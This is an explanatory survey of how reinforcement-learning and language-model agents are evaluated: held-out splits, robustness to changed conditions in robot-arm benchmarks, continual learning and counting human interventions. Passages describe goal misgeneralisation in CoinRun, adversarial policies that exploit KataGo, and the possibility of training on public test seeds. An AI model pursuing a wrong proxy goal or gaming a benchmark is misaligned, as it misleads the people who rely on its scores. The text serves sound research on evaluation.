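Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Training on an unlimited supply of levels gave the best test performance. With the number of levels fixed at 500, a different neural network reduced overfitting, as did standard techniques such as randomly altering parts of the image. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more than any of those techniques. This seems to conflict with the maze results, but Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect of randomness to vary a lot between environments.

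*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. The researchers trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers think the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum, so agents that learn general skills do better on the training levels too.

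These figures are specific to particular games and the algorithms of the time, so they may not apply to other tasks, such as robotics. But researchers can use the same procedure for other problems by training agents on sets of increasing size, plotting the training and test scores, and finding where they meet. Procgen's standard protocol deliberately limits training to 200 levels, which leaves plenty of room for a better algorithm to show an improvement.

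An agent that performs as well on test levels as on training levels may still not have learned the intended goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right in both sets of levels, so test scores can't show whether an agent looks for the coin or just runs right. Finding out requires deliberately changing the test levels, for example by moving the coin.

### The same levels for language models

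Researchers still use this framework. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, defines separate training and test distributions over hidden properties such as gravity and friction. Newer benchmarks also cover language-model agents, for which it is harder to define what counts as held out.

Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, puts both kinds of agent on the same generated levels. The benchmark has 37 tasks on a grid, such as escaping from mazes and pushing boxes onto targets, at four levels of difficulty. An agent can receive the same situation as an image, a grid of text characters or a written description. Each task and difficulty has 2,000 seeds for training and another 25 for testing. The score compares an agent with random play and with a hand-written program that solves the task:

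score = (agent's return − random return) / (program's return − random return)

Random play therefore scores 0, and an agent that matches the program scores 1.

| Agent | Training on these tasks | Overall score | Success on easy levels | Success on expert levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned | 250,000 example moves from the programs | 0.447 | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 0.309 | 49% | 19% |
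| PPO, from images | 2 million steps for each task and difficulty | 0.287 | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | None | 0.228 | 45% | 10% |

The rows come from identical levels, but they measure different kinds of generalisation. PPO's result comes from 148 separate policies, each tested on new levels of the one task and difficulty it trained on. Its fall from 61% on easy levels to 10% on expert levels means that expert levels are harder to learn, since no policy was trained on easy levels and tested on expert ones. GPT-5 mini never trained on Agentick, so the 2,000 training levels are as new to it as the 25 test levels, and comparing its scores on the two wouldn't show how well it generalises. Its original training data may have included descriptions of similar puzzles, but the split can't control for that.

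The harness also made a big difference for the untuned Qwen model, whose score rose from 0.023 to 0.228 when Berseth let it reason briefly before each move. After fine-tuning, reasoning had almost no effect. Berseth cautions that the comparison between agents doesn't equalise computing power or supervision. It also leaves out flagship models, so it doesn't show what the best language models can do.

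The test seeds are public and come from a fixed formula, so anyone can reproduce a result or train on the test levels. The leaderboard therefore depends on submitters' honesty.

### Heating buildings that the agent has never seen

*Building2Building* applies the same approach to controlling the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of buildings. It includes 6,000 generated buildings for EnergyPlus, an established building simulator, with 1,000 each of houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, small offices and medium-sized offices. The houses are modelled on those in Québec. The commercial buildings are spread over 16 places in North America and differ in size, window area, insulation and air leakage. An agent adjusts settings such as air flow, with two controls in a house and 36 in a medium-sized office.

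The developers put 90% of the buildings in the training set and 10% in the test set, keeping the proportion from each location the same in both. Otherwise, the test set might by chance have had more cold cities, and a drop in performance could have been due to the weather. This split tests the agent on new buildings from the same range as the training buildings. Harder settings include training on shops and testing on warehouses, or changing which equipment the agent controls.

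The reward is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target temperature, and some tasks add a penalty for energy use. To make scores comparable, an agent's total penalty is divided by that of a conventional controller, which reacts to the current temperature by fixed rules. A score below 1 means the agent did better than the conventional controller.

In the main generalisation experiment, PPO agents had to keep houses at a constant temperature through 90 days of winter. The developers compared three approaches on 100 test houses:

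- 100 specialists, each trained on the test house where it would be scored
- a general agent that trained on a new house from the training set in every episode
- a general agent that also received five facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction

The specialists did best by a substantial margin, and the agent with the extra facts came second. All three kept temperatures near the target in most houses, but both general agents failed badly in a few, while the specialists were consistent throughout. Those failures would matter much more to the owners of those houses than the median score, so the distribution of scores over test contexts is worth reporting.

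Part of the specialists' lead may have come from more practice in their own houses. Every agent trained for 4 million steps, or about 154 winters of 25,920 steps each. A specialist spent all of them in one house. If the 4 million steps include all the simulations that ran in parallel, a general agent trained in at most about 154 of the 900 training houses, for about one winter each. Longer training might narrow the specialists' lead.

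In another experiment, a single policy trained on four types of commercial building and then controlled 20 unseen buildings. It beat the conventional controller on some of them, even though the developers had given that controller an advantage by tuning it on test buildings. Any tuning on held-out contexts makes them part of the training, and it would be a more serious fault if it favoured the new method.

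Specialist agents, which are trained on the same building they are tested on, can still do badly. In shops, specialist PPO agents beat the conventional controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. In houses with a constant target and no energy penalty, they beat it in all eight houses in one season and in none in the other. If a general agent does badly on an unseen shop, the cause may well be that PPO has trouble learning to control shops at all. Evaluators can check for this by training an agent directly on some of the test contexts.

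### When a split tests nothing

The same check can also show that a test set isn't testing generalisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used it on language models that learn to answer exam-style questions, mostly in mathematics. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and an "oracle" copy on its test questions, then scored both on the test questions. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's relative advantage:

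OPG = (oracle's score − normally trained model's score) / oracle's score

A large OPG means the test questions require something that a model doesn't learn from the training questions. An OPG near zero means it made no difference whether the model had seen the test questions.

With reinforcement learning, the OPG was close to zero. Before any further training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 68.8% of the questions on MATH, a set of competition problems. It reached 74.0% whether it was trained on the training questions or the test questions. On HeadQA, which uses Spanish medical exams, its score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the training questions and to 75.6% after training on the test questions. The pattern held for another model family, a second reinforcement learning algorithm and several other sets of questions. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions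 was enough to reach 73.6%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, gave a very different result from reinforcement learning. On MATH, the model scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions, an OPG of 35%. Both scores are below the 68.8% it scored before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had damaged the model, which makes the contrast with reinforcement learning less clear.

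Chen and colleagues conclude that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to measure generalisation. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning is a poor way to memorise answers, even when the model trains on the test questions, because the model learns only whether its answer was right. Either way, a high score on unseen questions doesn't show that the model would cope with questions unlike those it trained on. The team used three stress tests to investigate whether it would.

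Chen and colleagues used one language model to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a separate model on each level. The 7B model trained on the easiest level averaged 78.6% across all levels, and the one trained on the hardest averaged 80.1%. On the hardest problems, though, they scored 52% and 64%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that averages hide differences in generalisation, but the second model had trained on those same hard problems. In a follow-up with held-out problems, the 7B models scored 50% and 52.5% on the hardest level, apparently a difference of one question. The 3B models showed a clearer effect, at 32.5% and 47.5%. The team had also used the held-out problems to decide which version of each model to keep, so the problems weren't fully held out.

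One study trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups of 80 that were progressively less similar in meaning to the training problems. Compared with the original model, the 7B version gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The steady decline across the groups is more convincing than the loss on the last one, which amounts to about two problems.

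Researchers rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied, for example by stating that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in the examples they describe, it still used the usual rule. The comparison doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused this behaviour.

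The distance test gives the best evidence that an agent can score well on a standard split and still generalise poorly. OPG is still a useful warning sign, and it takes little compute when training does. In Building2Building, by contrast, the specialists' clear lead suggests that the held-out houses do test generalisation to some extent.

### Judging each step instead of counting successes

Evaluators usually run an agent in many held-out environments and count its successes. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) object that this takes a lot of resources and doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. They propose checking every step of an attempt against a learned measure of progress, called a certificate.

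Their method applies to an ordered series of tasks. In one example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and in each new task the start and the goal move one unit further left. The certificate assigns a number to every state of every task, and has to meet four conditions along a set of example attempts:

1. It is zero or higher in safe states.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal.
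3. It is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one.
4. It is negative in unsafe states, such as a collision.

If the value starts at 10 and has to fall by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the car is guaranteed to reach the goal within 20 steps without hitting anything. Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate such a certificate, using successful and failed attempts from a planning program on the first four or five tasks. They then run each agent on later tasks and measure the percentage of steps that violate one of the certificate's conditions. The violations also show where an agent started to go wrong.

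One study compared ten algorithms on simulated cars and robot arms, with 15 unseen tasks for the cars and 6 for the arms. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there was an obstacle, and violations exceeded 90% in some runs.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, and entering an unsafe state must end the attempt. The tasks must form a regular series, and a planner must already be able to solve the early ones. A robot arm in a precise simulator might meet these conditions, but a robot working around people in a kitchen would not.

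The mathematical guarantee also covers only the example attempts. On later tasks, the certificate is itself a neural network working outside its training data, so it could be wrong in the same places as the agent. It might also penalise an agent that reaches the goal by an unusual but good route. Subramanian and colleagues counted violations and successes on the same unseen tasks, so their experiments show that the two measures agree, but not how many test environments the certificate would save.

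## Testing conditions the agent was not trained for

Held-out kitchens from the same range as the training kitchens may all have good lighting and dry floors, but an agent in use will eventually meet conditions outside that range. Evaluators can test how it handles them by deliberately changing the conditions and measuring how much performance falls.

### One change at a time, then two

The procedure starts with a list of what may differ between training and use.

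| What changes | Cup robot | Agent that works in a web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The light is dim | A page has new colours and fonts |
| Physics | The floor is wet | Pages load slowly or fail to load |
| Layout | The shelf has moved | A button is now in another menu |
| Instructions | "Get my mug" instead of "bring the cup" | The request has spelling mistakes |
| Goal | The cup is on the table and a vase is in its usual place | The cheapest flight is no longer at the top of the list |
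| Other agents | People walk through the kitchen | A seller tries to mislead it |

The evaluator measures success under normal conditions, then changes one condition and keeps everything else the same, including the starting positions and random seeds. If performance falls by more than chance could explain, the change must be responsible.

Evaluations need to test combinations of changes as well as single ones, because two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the cup robot brakes as soon as its camera detects the shelf. Dim light shortens the distance at which it detects the shelf, and a wet floor lengthens its stopping distance, so the robot could stop in time under either condition but hit the shelf under both.

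| Light | Floor | Typical detection distance | Typical stopping distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Dry | 3 m | 0.1 m | 96% |
| Dim | Dry | 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 95% |
| Bright | Wet | 3 m | 0.5 m | 94% |
| Dim | Wet | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 41% |

Dim light alone lowers the robot's success rate from 96% to 95%, and a wet floor alone lowers it to 94%. With both, the robot succeeds 41% of the time, because it usually sees the shelf too late to stop. If the effects were independent, it would succeed about 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.94 / 0.96).

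Six factors, each either changed or unchanged, give 64 combinations, 15 of which change exactly two factors. A practical plan is to test those 15, then add any larger combinations that are likely to occur in use.

The last step is to vary the size of a change and plot the success rate against it. In dim light, the robot would cope with wetter floors until its stopping distance reached about 0.4 metres, and then start hitting the shelf. The plot would show this limit, whereas a single test would make the robot look reliable if run at 0.3 metres and unreliable if run at 0.5 metres.

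### Changed backgrounds

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) ran an early test of how appearance affects agents in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*. They thought the standard simulators were too simple to show much about real-world performance, so they added real images to them. In one task, the agent uncovers a hidden picture bit by bit and has to identify what it shows. The best algorithms did well on handwritten digits but worse on photographs of objects.

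They also replaced the black backgrounds of 16 Atari games with videos of moving cars. Scores fell a lot in many games, and in some the agents failed completely. Random noise sometimes did much less harm. On Amidar, it hardly affected two of the algorithms, which did far worse with video. Adding noise is therefore a poor substitute for testing with natural images. However, like Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' agents, these agents had trained under the changed conditions, so the low scores show only that learning was harder.

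The agents controlling simulated MuJoCo robots learned from camera images, and replacing the floor in those images with a video made little difference to their scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole image with random noise, two algorithms still learned equally good policies. The steady scores were therefore not evidence of robustness, because the agents had learned to move the robots without using the images. Their policies were much like the repeating waves that Raffin and colleagues later tested.

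So if a change has no effect, the evaluator should remove that input altogether. If performance still doesn't fall, the agent wasn't using it.

### Robot arms

Researchers have recently run many such tests on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, and some then train further with reinforcement learning. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists four that score between about 97% and 99% on LIBERO. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny differences in where objects start.

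In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table gives the success rates of three of these models. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Background textures | 79% | 92% | 90% |
| Lighting | 80% | 86% | 88% |
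| Rewritten instructions | 61% | 82% | 80% |
| Objects added or moved | 70% | 77% | 77% |
| Blurred or foggy images | 79% | 77% | 74% |
| Camera position | 16% | 60% | 58% |
| Arm's starting pose | 7% | 37% | 37% |

The additional reinforcement learning had almost no effect on robustness, but a wrist camera helped a lot. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 60% with a wrist camera, while a version without one scored 17%. Changing one thing at a time is useful partly because it can suggest a fix like this.

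Results were even worse when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the standard tasks, fell to 0%. A newer model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one of LIBERO's four parts. Even with the target object removed, a model still reached for where it had been. The 70% for π0 in the table is much higher partly because that test mixes moved objects with extra ones, which π0 mostly ignored.

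In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested two models, X-VLA and π0.5, after moving objects 4 to 12 centimetres. Moving an object can put it out of reach, so they kept only the conditions in which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. Both models scored about 98% on the standard tasks, but with the objects moved, X-VLA scored 22% and π0.5 scored 90%. This is strong evidence that models with nearly equal standard scores can perform very differently when conditions change.

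Even so, part of a failure may come from a setting. These models plan several movements from each camera image, and the setting controls how many are carried out before using a new image. π0.5 scored 90% with 10 movements, but only 40% on the same moved objects with its default of 50.

Rewording the instructions hurt performance less than most other changes, so Fei and colleagues checked whether the models were using the instructions at all. On one part of LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, the model usually picked up the original one anyway. But on another part of LIBERO, where all ten tasks share one scene, Ide and colleagues gave models the instruction for a different task, and the models did the requested task in 76% to 99% of attempts. Models may learn to use the instruction only when the scene alone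 doesn't show which task to do.

Ide and colleagues also confirmed a fault that users had reported in LIBERO-Plus. Its software had added stray text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 85% of the instructions. Removing the text raised one small model's score from 7% to 59% on one part of the benchmark, so that model had been tested on the stray text as well as the intended change. The scores of eight of the ten models they tested, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, changed by at most 8 percentage points, so the table's figures for those two are probably about right.

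Fei and colleagues then tested the changes in pairs, using OpenVLA-OFT. Its standard success rate was 97%. In this experiment, it fell to 86% with new backgrounds alone and 57% with a moved camera alone. If these effects were independent, its success rate with both changes would have been about 51%, but it was 38%. All 15 pairs reduced success more than independence would predict, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. These interactions are much milder than the one in the invented table, but estimates based on single-change tests would still have been too optimistic.

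*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark of this kind, also takes into account the size of each change. It tested seven models on 22 changes, each at three strengths, and compared every attempt with one that had the same task and seed but no change. Average success ranged from 79% to 97% without changes and from 40% to 63% with them. Stronger changes hurt some models much more than others. OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 29% with medium blur and 2% with strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely even at the mildest level.

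Scores on LIBERO-Plus have improved since 2025. A model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 70% with a moved camera and 66% with a changed starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model with no extra training scored 80% over all the benchmark's variants, compared with 70% for OpenVLA-OFT. The same model scored 97% on the standard tasks.

Extra training can raise scores too. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations that varied the camera, lighting and other conditions. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose, which the additional demonstrations didn't cover. Because the model had trained with moved cameras, the 93% measures how well it handles new examples of a familiar condition. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the training covered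 before describing a test condition as unfamiliar.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

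Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

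p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over policies d

p_agent is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_device is its probability if the agent is following some arbitrary policy. In each case, η is how plausible the reward or policy was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions but p_agent is higher than p_device on average. These sums are impractical to calculate for most environments, and Langosco and colleagues calculated them only for a small grid world. In the video games, they compared the agents' behaviour with the behaviour expected from an agent pursuing a plausible wrong goal.

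A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent is ignoring the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often an agent that ignores the goal would reach it anyway.

More variety in training helped when it included the coin's position. Thousands of different levels didn't teach the agent to look for the coin, because the coin was always at the end. Placing it randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level.

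Sometimes training doesn't settle what the right goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach a line, whatever its colour. To find such cases before deployment, testers can look for anything that always accompanied the reward in training, such as a place or a colour, and separate it from the reward in the test.

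### Opponents that look for weaknesses

So far, the evaluator has chosen what to change. Another agent can instead search for the situations in which a policy does worst.

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of it. Their best opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into blunders, though even amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several top programs.

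KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness because they measured its average performance rather than the worst-case performance that Wang and colleagues were looking for.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences against adversarial attacks on Go programs. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from a known attack to the program's training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training against this version, the attacker won 92% of its games. In the second defence, a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns to improve for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, still won 81% of its games, although it won less often when the program searched further ahead. The third defence, a different type of neural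 network, had the same weakness.

A defence that works against every known attack may fail against the next one. Testers should train a new opponent against the current version of an agent and report how much computing power it took to beat the agent. The attackers trained against the Go program KataGo could freely consult its neural network during training, so developing an attack might be harder without that access.

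### Unfamiliar software

Language-model agents face new conditions whenever they use a program that hardly appeared in their training. In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five less common professional web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Their benchmark, GauntletBench, has 20 tasks for each application. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, whereas non-experts completed more than 80%.

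The human score shows that non-experts could do the tasks. But the tasks require an agent to follow events over time, read diagrams and reason in three dimensions. An agent might fail because the application is unfamiliar or because it struggles with these skills in any application. Giving it similar visual tasks in a well-known application would help to show which. The result dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

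Other tools make it easier to change one condition at a time. *WAREX* (2025) describes software that sits between an agent and a website and alters the traffic, for example by making a page fail to load or changing its content. The agent and its tasks stay the same, so testers can compare the results directly with an existing benchmark score.

The harness has to stay the same too. In *WebPageBench* (2026), which varies how the controls on a web page are built, one model completed about 75% of tasks when the harness gave it the page's underlying structure and 48% when it worked from screenshots. A tester who changed both the harness and the pages could not tell which had caused a drop in the completion rate.

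### Which changes matter

One objection to these tests is that any agent will fail if the conditions change enough. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, the robot arms failed almost completely, as people would if they couldn't see. Testers can also make a benchmark harder by choosing which tasks to include. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their models could solve, which left 10,030. This lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average only slightly, from 73% to 70%.

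The tasks were graded by how many of four models solved them, so the hardest level contains only tasks that none of them solved. Those four models' success rates are therefore bound to fall from the easiest level to the hardest. A plot of success rate against these levels can't show how far a camera can move before a model fails, so the horizontal axis should be a physical measurement such as degrees or centimetres.

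A change can also be possible but irrelevant to how a robot will be used. Fei and colleagues moved some cameras to twice their original distance, which is a useful test for a robot that will be set up in many different homes, but not for one whose camera is bolted to a factory wall. Chen, Li and colleagues' average gives all 22 changes equal weight, and ten of them affect the camera image. No particular workplace is likely to have that mix. It is also unclear whether such tests predict real performance better than standard ones. In a comparison with real robots, Ide and colleagues found that scores with moved objects ranked models no better than standard scores did.

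The best reply to the objection is to weight each condition by how likely it is in use and how much a failure there would cost:

expected cost per attempt = Σ p(s) × f(s) × c(s), summed over conditions s

Here p is the share of attempts made in a condition, f is the failure rate and c is the cost of one failure. Suppose the cup robot makes 1,000 trips, with 760 in bright light on a dry floor, 200 in dim light on a dry floor, 30 in bright light on a wet floor and 10 in dim light on a wet floor. The simple average of the four success rates in the invented table is 82%. Weighting the rates by the number of trips raises the average to 95%, and the dangerous combination hardly affects it.

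Weighting failures by their cost changes the result again. If each failure in the first three conditions is a dropped cup that costs £2, the roughly 42 failures cost about £84. If each failure in dim light on a wet floor is a collision that costs £150, the roughly six failures cost about £885. Trips in dim light on a wet floor would account for about 91% of the cost, though they are only one per cent of all trips. The owner should fix the lights or keep the robot off wet floors.

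The weights are hard to get right. Records of past use can show how often the light is dim, but estimating how often rare failures occur takes many runs. Past records help even less when the system has opponents, because a person who discovers a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. KataGo's weakness almost never mattered in ordinary games until people knew about it. For a system that others have a reason to attack, testers should therefore report both the weighted average and, separately, the worst result they can find.

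Some conditions are worth testing even if they will never occur. Nobody is likely to give a robot a blank instruction, so that test would get no weight in the average. But a robot that does equally well without an instruction may be ignoring its instructions, and could then bring the wrong cup when there are two on the shelf.

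## Testing an agent that runs without resets

An evaluator who dims the lights or moves the shelf usually still puts everything back after each attempt. These resets undo mistakes that the cup robot couldn't fix itself, such as knocking the cup out of reach. The robot also starts every fetch with a full battery, so the score doesn't measure whether it recharges in time. And if the robot's estimate of its own position drifts by a millimetre per trip, resetting after each trip keeps the error within a millimetre. After 50 trips without a correction, the error could reach five centimetres, and the gripper would miss the cup.

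Resets can also mislead an agent that is still learning. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that if nobody tells the agent about a reset, a resource it has used up reappears, so a regular world looks inconsistent to it.

### Two measures for an agent that nobody resets

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) formalise learning without resets. The environment draws a starting state once, and the agent then continues from whatever state its actions lead to. At each step t, the learning algorithm produces an action to take and a policy πₜ, which is its best guess so far at how to do the task. The action need not come from that policy. For example, a robot learning to close a door has to open it again before it can practise, even though opening doors is not part of its task.

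The first measure concerns the policy that somebody will eventually deploy:

D = Σ [J(π\*) − J(πₜ)], summed over all steps t

J(π) is the expected return of a policy π from a normal starting state, and π\* is the best possible policy. A low D means the algorithm found a good policy quickly. To estimate J(πₜ), the evaluator runs separate test episodes that the agent does not learn from.

The second measure is the average reward per step over the whole run:

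C = the limit of (1/h) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h] as h grows

C includes everything the agent does while practising, exploring and making mistakes. The two measures resemble the offline and online evaluation that Patterson and colleagues distinguish, except that here nobody resets the environment during learning. A company that trains a robot in its own workshop and then sells it should care about D. If the robot learns in the customer's home, C is the better measure, because the customer has to put up with the practice too.

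Sharma and colleagues tested how much ordinary algorithms depend on resets by training SAC on two Control Suite tasks and varying the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. The running cheetah did much worse as resets became rarer, but a small change to how SAC estimates future rewards fixed this. The same change didn't help a fish that had to swim to a target. Unlike the cheetah, which can keep running indefinitely, the fish has to leave the target before it can practise reaching it again.

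They then built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Besides plain SAC, they tested three methods designed for learning without resets. FBRL learns a second policy that undoes the task, R3L pushes the agent towards unfamiliar states between attempts, and VaPRL gives the agent a curriculum of practice. The table shows the final policies' scores on three of the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

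| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FBRL, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L, rare resets | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The special methods helped a lot with the mug and the door but hardly at all with the peg. On the other three tasks, training with frequent resets also gave the best policy.

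The two measures sometimes ranked the methods in opposite orders. On the mug task, R3L's final policy scored 0.96 and the standard method's scored 0.32, but over all of training the standard method earned 0.012 per step and R3L earned 0.001. An agent that has put the mug in the right place can collect reward by leaving it there, whereas R3L moves on to explore. Anyone reporting that an agent "learned without resets" therefore needs to state which measure they used.

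One reason for the failures is that agents drift. Without resets, the gripper spent more time in the corners of the table, and a four-legged robot wandered far from the places it was supposed to reach. But when an agent did learn, wandering made its policy less dependent on where it started. In a further test on the mug task, with starting positions spread over the whole table, performance fell by 37% for the policy trained with frequent resets, 14% for FBRL's and 2% for VaPRL's.

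These results come from five simulated runs per method, using algorithms from 2021, so they are weak evidence of what newer methods can do. The two measures don't depend on the algorithm, so evaluators can use them unchanged.

### Counting rescues

Neither measure includes the work of the person who rescues the agent. Counting interventions per hour is a simple way to add it. Suppose two cup robots each work a 40-hour week in the same office. Robot B drives faster than robot A but gets stuck more often. Each rescue takes somebody five minutes, during which the robot stands still.

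| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cups delivered | 480 | 480 |
| Rescues | 2 | 60 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Staff time on rescues | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average running time between rescues | 20 hours | 35 minutes |

The two robots have the same return, but robot B needs a person nearby all day. This difference matters even more if the office wants deliveries at night, when nobody is there. If the robots get stuck at random, the chance of getting through an eight-hour night without help is about 67% for robot A and about one in a million for robot B.

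Sharma and colleagues model rescues as a probability ε that, at any step, somebody puts the agent back in a starting state, so the expected interval between interventions is 1/ε steps. Ordinary training resets the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, which is often only seconds or minutes of operation. They suggest that an intervention every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days, may be reasonable. If the cup robots take ten steps a second, A is within that range, needing a rescue about every 720,000 steps, but B falls short of it, needing one about every 21,000.

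The evaluator should decide what counts as an intervention before the run starts. Picking the robot up clearly counts, and so does nudging the cup a little closer. With a coding agent, an intervention might be restarting the session, deleting a bad file or telling the agent to look in another folder. Recording how long each intervention took and who decided it was necessary also helps, because a nervous supervisor will step in sooner than a relaxed one. The return still has to be reported alongside the number of interventions, because a robot that never leaves its charger needs none but also gets nothing done.

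### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that runs for months may also keep learning for months, and this can go wrong in two opposite ways. In catastrophic forgetting, new learning damages abilities the agent already had. In loss of plasticity, the agent gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. According to Meinert and colleagues, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) found that a neural network that keeps updating on changing data can lose plasticity. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restarting the parts of the network that contribute least. It has no explicit rule for protecting abilities the agent isn't currently using, so it doesn't address catastrophic forgetting.

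The two faults look different on a performance curve, as long as the test returns to old conditions and also introduces new ones late in the run. Suppose the cup robot spends a month in kitchen A, a month in B, another month in A and then a month in C. The invented figures below are its success rates at the start and end of each month.

| Month | Kitchen | Healthy robot | Robot that forgets | Robot that loses plasticity |
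|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% |
| 2 | B | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% | 40% → 75% |
| 3 | A again | 90% → 90% | 40% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| 4 | C | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% | 40% → 55% |

The forgetful robot has to relearn kitchen A from scratch, so its curve drops at the start of the third month and then recovers. Somebody who tested it only at the end of each month would see four scores of 90% and miss the drop. The robot that is losing plasticity still knows kitchen A but learns less and less in each new kitchen. But kitchen C might be harder, so the evaluator should also train a fresh robot there. If the fresh robot reaches 90%, the kitchen's difficulty doesn't explain the first robot's lower score.

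If performance drops when the robot returns to kitchen A, the robot may have forgotten what it learned there. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent may also have kept the ability but be unable to tell that it applies. For example, if the owner of kitchen A wants cups on the desk and the owner of kitchen B wants them in the sink, the robot may know how to do both and still choose the wrong one. Telling it which rule applies would separate the two explanations. Performance can also dip briefly just after a change, which widely spaced measurements would miss.

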